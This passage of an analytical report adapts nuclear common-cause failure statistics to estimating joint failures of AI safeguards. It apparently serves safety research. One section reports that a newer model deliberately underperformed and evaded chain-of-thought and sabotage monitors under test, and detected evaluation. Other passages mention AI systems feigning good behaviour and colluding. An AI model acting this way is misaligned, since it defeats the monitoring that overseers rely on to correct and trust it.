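The smooth bell curve that Chen had fitted to pairs failed, but one shared variable can still represent such errors. Chen's explanation is that there are some problems that every model fails, and a single variable can represent this if the analyst lets the failure probability equal 1 for a small share of the problems.

A function q(θ) with conditional independence can therefore still be the right structure for safeguards. But an analyst who measures only how often pairs of safeguards fail together, and then assumes a smooth distribution for θ, may miss a small set of attempts that defeat every safeguard. This can happen with as few as three safeguards. In the earlier test of 10,000 harmful attempts, each safeguard failed on 1% of attempts, and shared events made each pair fail together on 0.04%. Those pair figures are consistent with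 shared events defeating all three safeguards on anywhere from 0% to 0.04% of attempts. The testers had to count the triple failures to learn that the true figure was 0.03%.

The error should be smaller for three safeguards than for 67 models. When Chen drew random groups of models, the ratio of observed to predicted cases in which every model was wrong rose with group size, from 1 for pairs, where the fit is exact by construction, to about 2.5 for all 67.

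### A beta factor of 0.46 for AI reviewers

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, a paper on the auditing of AI agents, went further and calculated an actual beta factor. Their subject is an AI auditor that checks the work of another AI system and may miss the same faults. They apply the beta-factor model, so every shared event makes all the reviewers miss the fault. If each reviewer misses a fraction p of all faults and the correlation between misses is ρ, their model implies that

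β = ρ / (1 − p(1 − ρ)).

The β of 0.46 is calculated from a ρ of 0.44, which comes from rounding Kohli's result to "two votes" from nine judges, and an assumed p of 0.10. Using Kohli's unrounded correlation of 0.391 would lower β to 0.42. Also replacing the assumed p with the judges' actual average error rate of 32.5% would raise it to 0.49. β is not very sensitive to these two inputs.

The assumption about shared events is a much bigger problem, and we can check it against Kohli's counts. The table treats the nine judges as identical, with the average error rate and correlation that Kohli measured. The one-factor row uses the same kind of bell curve as Chen.

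| Calculation | All nine judges wrong | All nine right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.00004 | 0.03 |
| Shared events that defeat every judge | 0.158 | 0.12 |
| One-factor model with a bell curve | 0.050 | 0.28 |
| Observed by Kohli | 0.051 | 0.29 |

The beta-factor calculation predicts that all nine judges will be wrong together at three times the observed rate. A typical judge erred on 325 sentence pairs, and the other eight were all wrong on only 51 of these, so events that make all nine err can account for at most 16% of a typical judge's errors. A β of nearly one half accurately describes how often two of these judges err together, but not how often all nine do. Most of the overlap comes from sentence pairs on which several judges erred and others did not, which the beta-factor model does not allow.

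Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this limitation, which they credit another researcher with raising, and describe the minimum implied by their β as an upper bound. They give an example with the same p and ρ as before, but in which the probability of a miss varies smoothly from fault to fault. In that example, 3.2% of faults get past all three reviewers, compared with 4.65% under their original assumption. With nine reviewers, 0.94% get past all of them, compared with 4.64%. For three safeguards, switching between these two assumptions changes the joint miss rate, but assuming independence would change it far more.

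Chen's mathematics results also fall between the predictions of the two assumptions. If every shared event defeated all the models, the average correlation of 0.53 would imply an all-wrong rate of at least 9%, because the average model must have erred at least as often as the best one. The bell curve predicted 2.1%, and the observed rate was 5.2%.

Ghanem and Al-Bander call their comparison with engineering practice "unflattering". They say beta factors in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, range from 0.005 to 0.05 for diverse programmable electronics, which is at most about a tenth of their own figure. I don't think we can learn much from the comparison. Engineers get the standard's values from a checklist, for hardware failures in equipment built to fail rarely. The AI figure comes from judges that were wrong a third of the time on sentences that people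 also disagreed about. Much of the gap could come from the task, even though both numbers are defined as the same fraction.

The other beta factors in the paper have even less support. Ghanem and Al-Bander use 0.90 for an auditor that runs the same model as the system it audits and 0.70 for one that runs a different version of that model, and they state that they chose both values themselves. These values help show how much a second reviewer of the same kind might add, but they are not evidence about any real reviewer.

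### Similarity as models improve

The best-known evidence for the second claim comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. More accurate models agree more often simply because they are right more often. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must give the same answer at least 80% of the time, even if they never make the same mistake. To test whether errors become more alike, Goel and colleagues designed a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They applied it to more than 100 models with publicly available weights, comparing each with models of similar capability from other developers, and found that average similarity rose with capability.

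A larger study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues had similar results. According to Chen's summary, errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same provider.

If the trend continues, upgrading both a classifier and a monitor may raise β, though the probability that both fail could still drop. Suppose the old versions each miss 20% of attacks and share half of those misses, while the new versions each miss 5% and share 80% of them. β rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but the share of attacks that both miss drops from 10% to 4%. The upgrade is still worthwhile, but a company that assumed β was still 0.5 would expect both to miss only 2.5% of attacks.

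The code experiment described above appears to contradict the trend. Nogueira and colleagues found that weaker models tended to fail alike, while stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. One pair that included the strongest model had an overlap score of 0.80, compared with 2.40 for a pair of weak models.

Part of this difference may come from how the score works. If two weak programs fail the same five of a problem's ten tests, their score is 3, the highest possible. If a strong program fails only one of those five tests and passes the rest, its score with a weak program is 1, even though the weak program shares its only failure. The score therefore tends to be lower for pairs of unequal strength. Goel and colleagues avoid this by comparing models of similar capability, which is also the more relevant comparison for a developer that updates all its safeguards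 at once.

The two studies also measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues looked at programs, which can go wrong in many ways, and compared 12 models of widely varying strength. Overall, the evidence leans towards the second claim, but it may not hold for every task. Neither study varied the capability of a guarded model, so neither tests the third claim.

### Shared weaknesses of alignment techniques

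Dung and Mai address the third claim more directly, but through argument rather than measurement. Growth in capability is only one of the seven conditions they compare, and the table counts their summary ratings for all seven.

| Condition | Techniques vulnerable | Unclear | Not vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot or will not bear the cost of safety | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Capability grows extremely far or in sudden jumps | 4 | 1 | 2 |
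| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| AI systems collude with each other | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Lessons from safety training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways | 6 | 0 | 1 |

By this count, capability is one of several widely shared weaknesses, but not the most widely shared. The most worrying overlap is among the three cheapest techniques: feedback from people, feedback from another AI model, and training a strong model on a weaker one's judgements. Dung and Mai judge all three vulnerable to the same five conditions. The techniques they consider least vulnerable would cost developers much more. One of these is iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a task into parts for weaker AI systems to solve. Its ratings are uncertain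 because Dung and Mai mark it as safe from feigned good behaviour and from collusion in their summary table, but describe it as open to both in the text.

An analyst can't turn these counts into a beta factor, because each rating records only that a technique might fail under a condition, not how likely the condition is or how often the technique would then fail. The ratings are more useful for deciding where to look for shared causes, and so which safeguards to test together.

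### Safeguards across two generations of models

Testing the third claim requires evidence of how well safeguards perform as the guarded model becomes more capable. The most relevant recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI describes Astra as the most capable model it has broadly deployed and compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In that comparison, some safeguards got stronger and one got weaker.

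| Safeguard or behaviour | Change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Resistance to attempts to bypass refusals | Significantly stronger |
| Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads | Significantly stronger |
| Safe responses to difficult requests | Better, with fewer needless refusals |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in simulated coding work | About half as many flags, over more than 54,000 tasks |
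| Monitoring of the model's written reasoning | Weaker |

The decline concerns monitors that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over this text than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

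These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can do but not how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI also found no sign that the model hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and suggested the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The company still called the decline serious, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026).

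The news site Forkast reports that Astra's system card, the technical document published with the model, rates monitors that look only at what the model does as more effective for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. If so, the effectiveness of two kinds of monitor changed in opposite directions between the two models, and treating them as a single safeguard with one q(θ) would hide the difference.

This is evidence against the strong version of the premise, that all safeguards weaken together as capability rises. It is also some evidence for a weaker version, because a model that controls its reasoning better is harder to monitor through that reasoning. But all of it comes from one developer's account of two of its own models, and there are several reasons not to attribute the changes to capability.

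Most importantly, OpenAI changed the safeguards along with the model. OpenAI says it has strengthened its protections against cyber abuse with every launch since February 2026, when it released the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. For GPT-5.6, these improvements included classifiers that read the model's internal activity. Astra also had new training to resist attacks. Its refusals may therefore be stronger because OpenAI's extra work outweighed the weakening effect of higher capability.

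It is similarly unclear whether greater capability caused the weaker monitoring. Axios reports a debate about whether OpenAI had trained Astra in ways that could make it and later models harder to monitor. If the training method caused the decline, an equally capable model trained differently might not show it.

The tests may also overstate how well the safeguards work. Part of OpenAI's testing checks that attacks from earlier rounds no longer work, which reveals little about attacks that nobody has tried yet, though OpenAI also ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found signs in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort that Astra had detected that it was being tested. A model that detects a test may behave better in it than in use. Published comparisons could also be skewed in the safeguards'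 favour, because a developer is more likely to delay a model whose safeguards have clearly weakened.

A cleaner test would use an unchanged monitor and the same harmful tasks on several guarded models of increasing capability. Researchers could do this for monitors and classifiers, which are separate from the guarded model, but not for refusal training, which is part of it. They would also need to record which safeguards failed on each attempt. OpenAI's overview compares the safeguards one at a time, so it does not show whether Astra's monitors also miss the attempts that get past its refusals.

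## Estimating the parameters with and without operating records

A company that recorded which of its safeguards failed on each harmful attempt would have the kind of data nuclear analysts use to estimate alpha factors, but a newly built stack of safeguards has no such record. Following the nuclear procedure from the first failure report to the final estimate makes it easier to see what analysts can still estimate without those reports.

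### From a failure report to an alpha factor

Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures for the NRC. Its analysts search failure reports from US nuclear plants for events in which several components failed together. Two analysts check each event's classification, a risk analyst then compares the results with experience, and outside experts review them. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, describe these checks and add that the classification still depends on engineering judgement, because two analysts can interpret the same event differently.

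The reports leave room for interpretation. One pump may have stopped while its neighbour only lost some flow, or two valves may have failed a week apart for reasons that look similar. Analysts therefore score each event between 0 and 1 in three respects: how completely each component failed (the degradation value), how close together the failures came (the timing factor), and how likely they are to share a cause (the shared-cause factor). From these scores they calculate an impact vector, a row of numbers that gives the event's contribution to the counts of single, double and triple failures, and so on.

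If one cause clearly disabled exactly two components in a group of four, the impact vector is (0, 1, 0, 0). A less clear event in the database, in a group of two, has the vector (1.8, 0.1). This vector results if both components failed completely but the timing and shared-cause factors multiply to only 0.1. The event then counts as one pair failure with weight 0.1 and two separate single failures with weight 0.9 each, which add up to 1.8. The total number of failed components is still 1.8 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.

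Testers could score an attack on AI safeguards in the same way. Suppose the classifier and the monitor both miss an attempt entirely, while the guarded model writes only part of the attack code, which the testers score as half a failure of refusal training. The failures occur on the same attempt, so the timing factor is 1, and the testers are 50% sure that they share a cause. If they do, two or three safeguards failed together, with equal probability, so this case adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the count of double failures and the same to the count of triple failures. The case where the causes are separate adds 0.5 × (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.25 single failures. The impact vector is (1.25, 0.25, 0.25).

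Adding up the vectors of all events, together with the failures that were plainly independent, gives the counts n_1, n_2, ..., n_m. The alpha factors are then

α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + ... + n_m).

Statisticians call this the maximum likelihood estimate, because these values make the observed counts as probable as possible.

Nuclear analysts also have to combine records from groups of different sizes. To use a record from a group of four in an estimate for a group of three, they "map it down" by imagining the group with one component removed. A triple failure in the larger group then counts as three-quarters of a pair failure and one-quarter of a triple failure, because three of the four components that could be removed had failed. Mapping up from a smaller group requires a guess at how the extra component would have behaved. Analysts express this guess as ρ, the probability that a shock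 that need not disable the whole group disables any given component. They at first allowed values of ρ up to 0.85, but in 2003 they judged that figure very conservative and lowered the recommended maximum to 0.5.

The guess matters most for complete failures, in which every member of a group fails. Between 1997 and 2015, the database recorded 12 complete failures of groups of three. Ordinary mapping with ρ = 0.5 would have added 27 more, 10 from larger groups and 17 from the 34 complete failures of pairs. To avoid inventing so many, Ma, Atwood and Schroeder fitted a curve to the share of complete failures at each group size, which gave 11.8 for groups of three. Their counts for groups of three follow.

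| Source of the count | One component | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, scaled to the group size | 4,296.9 | – | – |
| Partial common-cause events, after mapping | 109.2 | 64.7 | 9.3 |
| Complete common-cause events, from the curve | – | – | 11.8 |
| Total | 4,406.1 | 64.7 | 21.0 |
| Alpha factor | 0.9809 | 0.0144 | 0.0047 |

An estimate of α_3 from nearly 4,500 failure events depends mostly on about 21 of them, and much of that 21 came from rules for adjusting the data. A company that attacks its own three safeguards together would not need to map data from groups of other sizes, because every record would already concern a group of three.

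### Adding a prior distribution

The plain estimate is unreliable when a count is zero, as it was for α_3 and α_4 in the example with four components and 36 failure events. Analysts therefore start with a prior distribution over the alphas and update it with the counts.

The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of fractions that add up to 1. For three components it has three positive weights, a_1, a_2 and a_3, and a density proportional to

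α_1^(a_1 − 1) × α_2^(a_2 − 1) × α_3^(a_3 − 1).

The probability of the observed counts is proportional to α_1^n_1 × α_2^n_2 × α_3^n_3. Multiplying the two expressions, as Bayes' theorem requires, just adds the exponents, so the posterior is another Dirichlet distribution with weights a_k + n_k. Its mean is

E[α_k] = (a_k + n_k) / (A + N),

where A is the sum of the weights and N the number of failure events. The weights work like failure events that the analyst has already seen. If A is 16, the prior counts for as much as 16 real events, and the data begin to outweigh it only at the seventeenth. Troffaes and colleagues call this total the learning parameter, because it controls how quickly new data change the estimate.

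The alphas are only proportions. To turn them into probabilities, the analyst also needs Q_t, which is estimated by dividing the number of component failures by the number of demands on those components. In the earlier test, three safeguards faced 10,000 attempts each and failed 300 times in total, so Q_t was 300/30,000, or 0.01. Here too the analyst can add a prior, usually a beta distribution, which is the Dirichlet distribution for two outcomes. With prior weights *a* for failure and *b* for success, *f* failures on D demands give a posterior mean of (a + f)/(a + b + D).

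The estimate of Q_t uses the number of demands and failures, while the estimates of the alphas use only the failures. Suppose testers run 10,000 attempts against a classifier, a monitor and refusal training, and none of them fails. This is good evidence that Q_t is small. With equal prior weights of 1 and 30,000 demands (10,000 for each safeguard), the mean drops from 0.5 to about 0.00003. The alphas don't change, because there are no failures to divide into single, double and triple ones, so a company with an excellent test record could still know nothing about whether its safeguards would fail separately or together.

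### The same formulas with no records

With no failure events, the estimate of every alpha is 0/0, which is undefined. If there are also no demands, the estimate of Q_t is undefined too. Adding a prior makes the formula return a number, but E[α_k] is then just the prior mean, a_k/A, and the posterior is identical to the prior, including its spread. Risk-analysis software will still report a mean and an uncertainty interval, in the same format as results based on decades of operation.

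Section 5.5.6 of NUREG/CR-5485 advises analysts who have no common-cause data for a component to use a generic prior, and it supplies one for each group size. For a group of three, the weights are 15.2, 0.387 and 0.413. They sum to 16, so the means are 0.95 for α_1, 0.024 for α_2 and 0.026 for α_3. The distribution of α_3 is very skewed, with about half of the probability below 0.01 and about 5% above 0.1.

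These weights come from failures of pumps, valves, generators and other equipment in US nuclear plants between 1980 and 1995. They are reasonable for a new kind of pump because people build, house and maintain it much as they did the old ones. An analyst who uses them for a classifier, a monitor and refusal training assumes that AI safeguards belong to the same population as that equipment.

Nuclear analysts are much more cautious about extending their own data. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC, discusses whether parameters estimated from single reactor units can also cover diesel generators at two neighbouring units. The results could be too conservative, because equipment in different units is probably less strongly coupled, and the laboratory plans a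 separate study to find out. Applying diesel generator parameters to a monitor that reads an AI model's log would be a far larger extrapolation.

The direction of the error for AI safeguards is also hard to guess. When two nuclear components fail together, it is rarely by chance, because each seldom fails, but safeguards under skilled attack may fail often enough to coincide by chance. In the earlier example with two versions of a model, counting every coincidence as a shared event gave an α_3 of 0.11, four times the mean of the generic prior, although capability was the only shared cause.

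The generic prior also contains no information about Q_t. Its mean values imply that a shared event disables all three components with probability 0.072 × Q_t, which is 0.0007 if each safeguard fails on 1% of attempts and 0.014 if each fails on 20%. An analyst without records has to get Q_t from another source, and for AI safeguards it is likely to change with every new model.

### How strongly the generic prior resists new data

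Suppose a company adopts the generic prior and then begins to collect records. Its first 20 failure events include 5 in which all three safeguards failed. The observed α_3 is 0.25, but the posterior mean is

(0.413 + 5)/(16 + 20) = 0.15.

The estimate is 40% below what the company has seen, because the prior adds 16 imaginary events based on nuclear plant data, and these include less than half of one triple failure. The prior would matter far less in a large test. With the 291 failure events in the earlier joint test, 3 of them triple, the prior raises α_3 only from 0.0103 to 0.0111.

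The 1998 prior is also out of date. The NRC's analysts have revised it several times with newer data, and the mean of α_3 has dropped to less than a fifth of its original value. The table compares the 1998 prior with two later versions, both documented by Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, and shows the estimates each would give with the same 20 events.

| Prior for three components | Plant data used | Total weight | Mean α_3 | Mean α_3 after 5 triple failures in 20 events |
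|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUREG/CR-5485 (1998) | 1980–1995 | 16.0 | 0.0258 | 0.150 |
| White paper (2010) | 1995–2005 | 54.5 | 0.0059 | 0.071 |
| Revised prior (2021) | 1997–2015 | 59.1 | 0.0047 | 0.067 |

For plant equipment, the newer priors are better because they reflect recent conditions and a more careful treatment of complete failures. For AI safeguards, they would be worse in one important respect, because they carry almost four times as much weight. If a quarter of all failure events continued to defeat all three safeguards, the company's estimate would reach 0.225 after about 130 failure events with the 1998 prior, but only after about 520 with the 2021 prior.

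Even in the nuclear industry, the source of a prior has sometimes been hard to trace. The NRC's reports did not document how analysts had calculated the 1998 weights, and Ma, Atwood and Schroeder found the best description in the 2010 white paper. They also found that the official software was using a table of priors from 2005, although the reports that accompanied its estimates had printed a newer one since 2007. A company that borrows such numbers should record which version it used, because choosing a different version from the table changes the estimate more than fivefold before the first event and still more than twofold after 20 events.

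### Nuclear records are getting scarcer

Even the nuclear industry is starting to run short of data on common-cause failures. The 2026 paper by Ma and colleagues counts the events in the NRC database since 1997.

| Period | Common-cause events per year | Complete failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 32.8 | 5.0 |
| 2002–2006 | 21.2 | 4.6 |
| 2007–2011 | 15.6 | 2.8 |
| 2012–2016 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
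| 2017–2020 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

The rate of shared failures fell by a factor of ten in two decades, and the last four years had only 13 events, 2 of them complete failures. This decline is good for safety, but it leaves less data for estimating the parameters. The analysts use a rolling 15-year window, so early years with many events drop out as years with very few are added. The paper predicts that estimation will become "more and more difficult" and suggests that it may need a new method.

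Analysts of nuclear plant data have repeatedly moved their starting date forward, from 1980 to 1985, then to 1991 and then to 1997, because the older years had far more shared failures than the later ones. Keeping the old events would make the estimates look more precise, but the plants have changed too much for those events to be representative. An AI developer who applied the same rule would have a much shorter window of usable data, because models and their safeguards can change within months. Records from two or three releases ago may be as unrepresentative as the nuclear data of the early 1980s.

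The 2026 paper also casts doubt on the word "generic". When analysts calculated separate priors for different types of component, the mean alphas for shared failures came out 40–70% below the generic ones for pumps and generators, 20–100% above them for valves, and two to three times as high for strainers, the screens that keep debris out of cooling water. A strainer's value is therefore somewhere between three and ten times a pump's. These are all passive or mechanical devices in the same industry, under the same regulator. The laboratory now prefers the component-specific priors and plans to use them in its next update. (The paper also divides the alphas by cause of failure, which is a way of making them depend on circumstances.)

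The gap between the specific and the generic estimates usually narrowed once the analysts added the observed failures. An analyst of AI safeguards with no observed failures would have no way to narrow it and no basis for choosing between the pump's prior and the strainer's, so the whole difference between the two priors would carry into the result.

### Scoring the design instead of counting failures

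Engineers who lack failure records often estimate β from the design, and they can use the checklist in Part 6 of IEC 61508 to do so. A system earns points for measures that should prevent shared failures, such as running the cables of redundant channels along separate routes, using different technologies in each channel, testing the equipment against heat and vibration, and training the people who maintain it. The total determines β. For signal-processing electronics, 120 points or more give a β of 0.005, and fewer than 45 give 0.05. For sensors and devices such as shut-off valves, β ranges from 0.01 to 0.10.

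The method assumes that the listed measures are the ones that matter and that the points reflect how much each one helps. The points came from engineering judgement and cover only hardware. IEC 61508 addresses software mistakes through requirements on how engineers develop and check software, without assigning a probability to those mistakes. Refusal training, classifiers and monitors fail mainly because of what they have or haven't learned, which is much closer to a software mistake than to a worn part.

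The checklist also gives a β of at most 0.10, even to a system that earns no points. If AI safeguards depend on each other anywhere near as strongly as Ghanem and Al-Bander's figure for AI reviewers implies, their true β is above that maximum.

Software in nuclear plants raises the same difficulty, because digital control systems are so reliable and so varied that they have left few records of shared failures. In 2024 the NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether operating experience could supply common-cause parameters for these systems, and the 2026 paper lists the work as unfinished. Meanwhile, some engineers have adapted partial-beta scoring to software. This method is related to the Unified Partial Method that British analysts use for reactors. The analyst grades a group of programs on several subfactors, for example how far their designs differ, how similar their inputs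 are and how thoroughly engineers have analysed and tested them. Each grade adds a set amount to β.

The software version also lets one component belong to several groups, each with its own β. That would help with the monitor, which shares training data with the classifier and a log summary with the human reviewer. An analyst could score the two links separately instead of applying a single β to all three safeguards.

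A similar list for AI safeguards might include whether two safeguards come from the same developer, use the same underlying model, or learned from the same collection of attacks. Drawing up the list is easier than deciding how much each item should add to β. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* offers some guidance, since it found that judges that differed only in their random seed shared more errors than different models did. But a correlation between judges on harmless text is not a β for safeguards under attack. Setting the points properly would require records of joint failures, and the analyst is using a checklist because those records are missing. No published scoring system appears to have been checked against measured joint failures of AI safeguards.

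Checklists have another weakness when the suspected shared cause is capability. They grade the safeguards and their surroundings, so the score stays the same until somebody changes one of these. Replacing the guarded model with a more capable one could change both Q_t and the dependence between failures without making any answer on the checklist wrong.

### Asking experts

AI risk modellers more often fill gaps with expert elicitation, a structured way of asking knowledgeable people for probabilities. Typically, each expert gives an estimate in private, reads the others' reasons, and can then revise the estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues use probability bands for a similar purpose, since an expert may be able to choose an order of magnitude but not defend a precise figure.

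Few experts on AI would have an opinion about γ or α_3, but they could answer questions about conditional failures. For three exchangeable safeguards, three questions are enough. How often does a harmful attempt get past one safeguard? Of the attempts that get past one, how many also get past a second? And of those, how many get past the third? Suppose the answers are 1%, 11% and 93%. Multiplying them gives a probability of about 0.001 that all three fail. The chance that at least one other safeguard fails when the first does is 2 × 0.11 − 0.11 × 0.93, so β is about 0.12. Both others fail with probability 0.11 × 0.93, and dividing this by β gives a γ of about 0.87. (These ratios count coincidences as shared failures.)

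The answers in this example match the wording trick that defeated all three safeguards on one attempt in a thousand. An expert who had never heard of the trick and had seen only separate tests of each safeguard would have had no reason to answer 11% or 93% rather than 1%. Answering 1% to all three questions would give a result a thousand times lower. Elicitation can bring out what people know, but they have had fewer chances to learn about dependence between safeguards than about any other part of the problem.

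Asking more experts helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If ten experts have read the same few reports of attacks on AI models, they will tend to make the same errors. Ten experts with an average error correlation of 0.4 would count as only 2.2 independent experts under the formula that Kohli applied to AI judges. A narrow spread of answers would then reflect their shared reading more than the condition of the safeguards.

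An analyst who uses expert opinion as a prior must also decide how many observed failure events the opinion should count as. Troffaes and colleagues suggest asking the expert how many single failures in a row they would need to see before halving the probability of a multiple failure. With a Dirichlet prior, the answer equals the total weight A, so if the expert says ten, the opinion counts as much as ten observed events. An analyst who adopts the 2021 nuclear prior for AI safeguards is therefore claiming that it would take 59 single failures to halve that probability, which is surprisingly strong confidence for someone who has not seen any.

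A company could check experts' estimates of joint failure fairly easily by collecting them before a joint test and comparing them with the number of joint failures counted in the test. No one seems to have made this comparison for AI safeguards.

### Replacing one prior with a set of priors

When data are sparse, the choice of prior can change the estimate a great deal. Troffaes and colleagues show this with the 35 single failures and one pair failure in a group of four. A prior with a mean of 0.005 for α_4 and a total weight of 10 gives a posterior mean of about 0.001. A uniform prior, with a weight of 1 for each alpha, gives 0.025 from the same data. They call the variation between priors "somewhat alarming".

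Troffaes and colleagues instead use a set of priors, a method called robust Bayesian estimation. The analyst gives a range for the prior mean of each alpha and a range for the total weight, updates every prior in the set, and reports the lowest and highest posterior means. For the group of four, they allow prior means for α_4 between 0 and 0.005 and total weights between 1 and 10, which gives posterior means for α_4 between 0 and 0.0011.

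A high upper weight keeps the estimates for multiple failures from falling to zero too quickly after a run of single failures. With a fixed weight of 2, a common default, Troffaes and colleagues found that 36 events without a triple failure reduced α_3 far more than seemed sensible. A low lower weight widens the range when the data contradict the prior, which alerts the analyst to a conflict that a single prior would have hidden in an average.

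An analyst who knows nothing about the alphas can allow every possible prior mean. Before any data, α_3 can then be anywhere from 0 to 1, which covers everything from full independence to three safeguards that always fail together. If the prior has a total weight of 10 and 5 of the first 20 failure events are triple failures, the range narrows to between 5/30 and 15/30, or 0.17 to 0.50. This range includes the observed value of 0.25, whereas all three versions of the nuclear prior give estimates below 0.25.

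The width of this range is A/(N + A), whatever the data are. It is a third after 20 events and a tenth after 90. The range narrows slowly, but the formula gives the company a realistic idea of how many failures it must observe and how little it can claim until then.

A set of priors covers only the disagreements that the analyst thought to include. The uniform prior's estimate of 0.025 for α_4 falls outside the set's range of 0 to 0.0011, even though both use the same 36 events, because the set allowed no prior mean above 0.005. Troffaes and colleagues also work through an invented but realistic example of two power lines that failed together three times in 12 years, or 0.25 times a year. Their priors, taken from plausible national statistics, allow for a range of failure rates and a range of shared fractions. Multiplying the resulting bounds gives between about 0.19 and 0.24 double failures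 a year, which is below the observed rate. There are good reasons to let national experience temper a short local record for power lines, but nobody has comparable experience with AI safeguards.

Applying the method to AI safeguards would also make one of its assumptions less plausible. To combine the bounds on Q_t with the bounds on the alphas, Troffaes and colleagues treat the two as independent, which they describe as the usual assumption. Uncertainty about capability would make them dependent, because capability affects both. The analysts with three safeguards were 90% sure that each failed with probability 0.01, and otherwise believed the probability to be 0.5. If each safeguard fails with probability q, independently of the others at a given capability, the other two fail alongside the first with probability q². The average of q² is 0.025 and the average of q is 0.059, so treating them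 as independent gives 0.0015 for the probability that all three fail. The correct figure is 0.0125, more than eight times as high, because the safeguards are most likely to fail together when each is most likely to fail.

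## Using tests, earlier models and bounds in place of records

Nuclear analysts seldom have enough shared failures from the plant they are studying, so they borrow events from other plants and adjust for the differences. An AI developer might try to do the same by applying the joint failures that testers recorded with an earlier model to its successor.

### Borrowing events from other plants

NUREG/CR-5485 has analysts judge whether the root cause of each borrowed event could arise at the target plant, and whether the same coupling factor would spread it to several components there. They express each judgement as an applicability factor of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1, and multiply the event's impact vector by both factors.

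Suppose contaminated fuel stopped two of four diesel generators at one plant, which gives the impact vector (0, 1, 0, 0). The target plant tests its fuel on delivery, so the analysts choose a factor of 0.1 for the root cause. It also keeps some of the fuel in separate tanks, so they choose a factor of 0.5 for the coupling. The event then counts as 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 of a pair failure.

Because no factor is higher than 1, the method can lower the weight of an old event but never raise it. A plant that never tests its fuel and is ten times as likely as the original plant to suffer the same failure gets a factor of 1, the same as a plant that is equally likely to suffer it. This does little harm in an industry where shared failures have steadily become rarer, but it means the method can't account for safeguards that have weakened since the testers gathered the data, which is the most important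 case for AI.

In the earlier joint test, three events in 10,000 attempts defeated all three safeguards. If a more capable model raised that number to 500, the analyst would still count only three, even with the applicability factors at their maximum of 1. The analyst could raise α_3 by discounting the single failures more heavily, but that would imply that single failures are less relevant to the new model, when they may have become more common too. If factors above 1 were allowed, a factor of 10 would make the updating formulas treat three observed events as thirty. A larger factor would make the estimate look more certain, even though the factor itself was a guess.

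The NRC currently discounts the common-cause failure parameters for generators and water pumps that can serve either of two neighbouring reactors. Some plant models had applied the ordinary alpha factors across both reactors. A preliminary review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactors, so the NRC now tells analysts in its handbook to multiply the cross-reactor parameters by 0.1. It calls this an interim measure, asks analysts to record it as a key uncertainty, and recommends repeating the calculation with other values. A developer who wanted to scale data on old joint failures up or down for a new AI model would need comparable evidence of how joint failures change with capability.

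### Why separate pass rates are not enough

Most developers could supply a pass rate for each safeguard, but those rates do not determine β or the alphas. Suppose three safeguards each fail on 100 of 10,000 attempts, so each has a pass rate of 99%. If no two fail on the same attempt, there are 300 single failures, β is 0 and α_1 is 1. If they always fail together, the pass rates are the same, but there are 100 triple failures, β is 1 and α_3 is 1.

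Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help. For three exchangeable safeguards, there are three unknowns, Q_1, Q_2 and Q_3, but the pass rates give only one equation, Q_t = Q_1 + 2Q_2 + Q_3. Without exchangeability, there are seven unknowns and three equations.

A company could instead run each attempt through the whole stack and stop as soon as one safeguard blocks it. This gives the correct rate at which all three fail, but it distorts the alphas. If testers had run the earlier test this way, with refusal training first and the classifier second, they would have seen only 95 of the 285 single failures, those of refusal training, ignoring failures that coincide by chance. If the three pair events each involved a different pair, the testers would miss one because refusal training would block the attempt. Another would look like a single failure because the classifier would block the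 attempt before it reached the monitor. The record would then contain 96 single failures, one pair and three triples. The estimate of α_3 would be 0.03, nearly three times the correct 0.0103, and β would be 0.10 instead of 0.05.

### A joint test

A usable test has to send the same demands to every safeguard and record how each one responds, even when another has already succeeded. Kelly and Hemphill (1988) state the first requirement for nuclear equipment in *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events*. Their formulas assume that each demand on a system is also a demand on every unit in it, and they warn that the estimates are not valid otherwise.

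For refusal training, a classifier and a monitor, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The testers fix the version of the guarded model and of each safeguard, and change nothing until the test ends.
2. They draw harmful attempts from a stated mix and label each with its type of attack, so that later readers can tell fifty different attacks from fifty rewordings of one.
3. They send each attempt to the guarded model and record whether it refuses. If it does, they obtain the harmful actions from a version without refusal training, so that the classifier and the monitor still have something to judge.
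4. They hide each safeguard's verdict from the others, unless the safeguards would share verdicts in real use.
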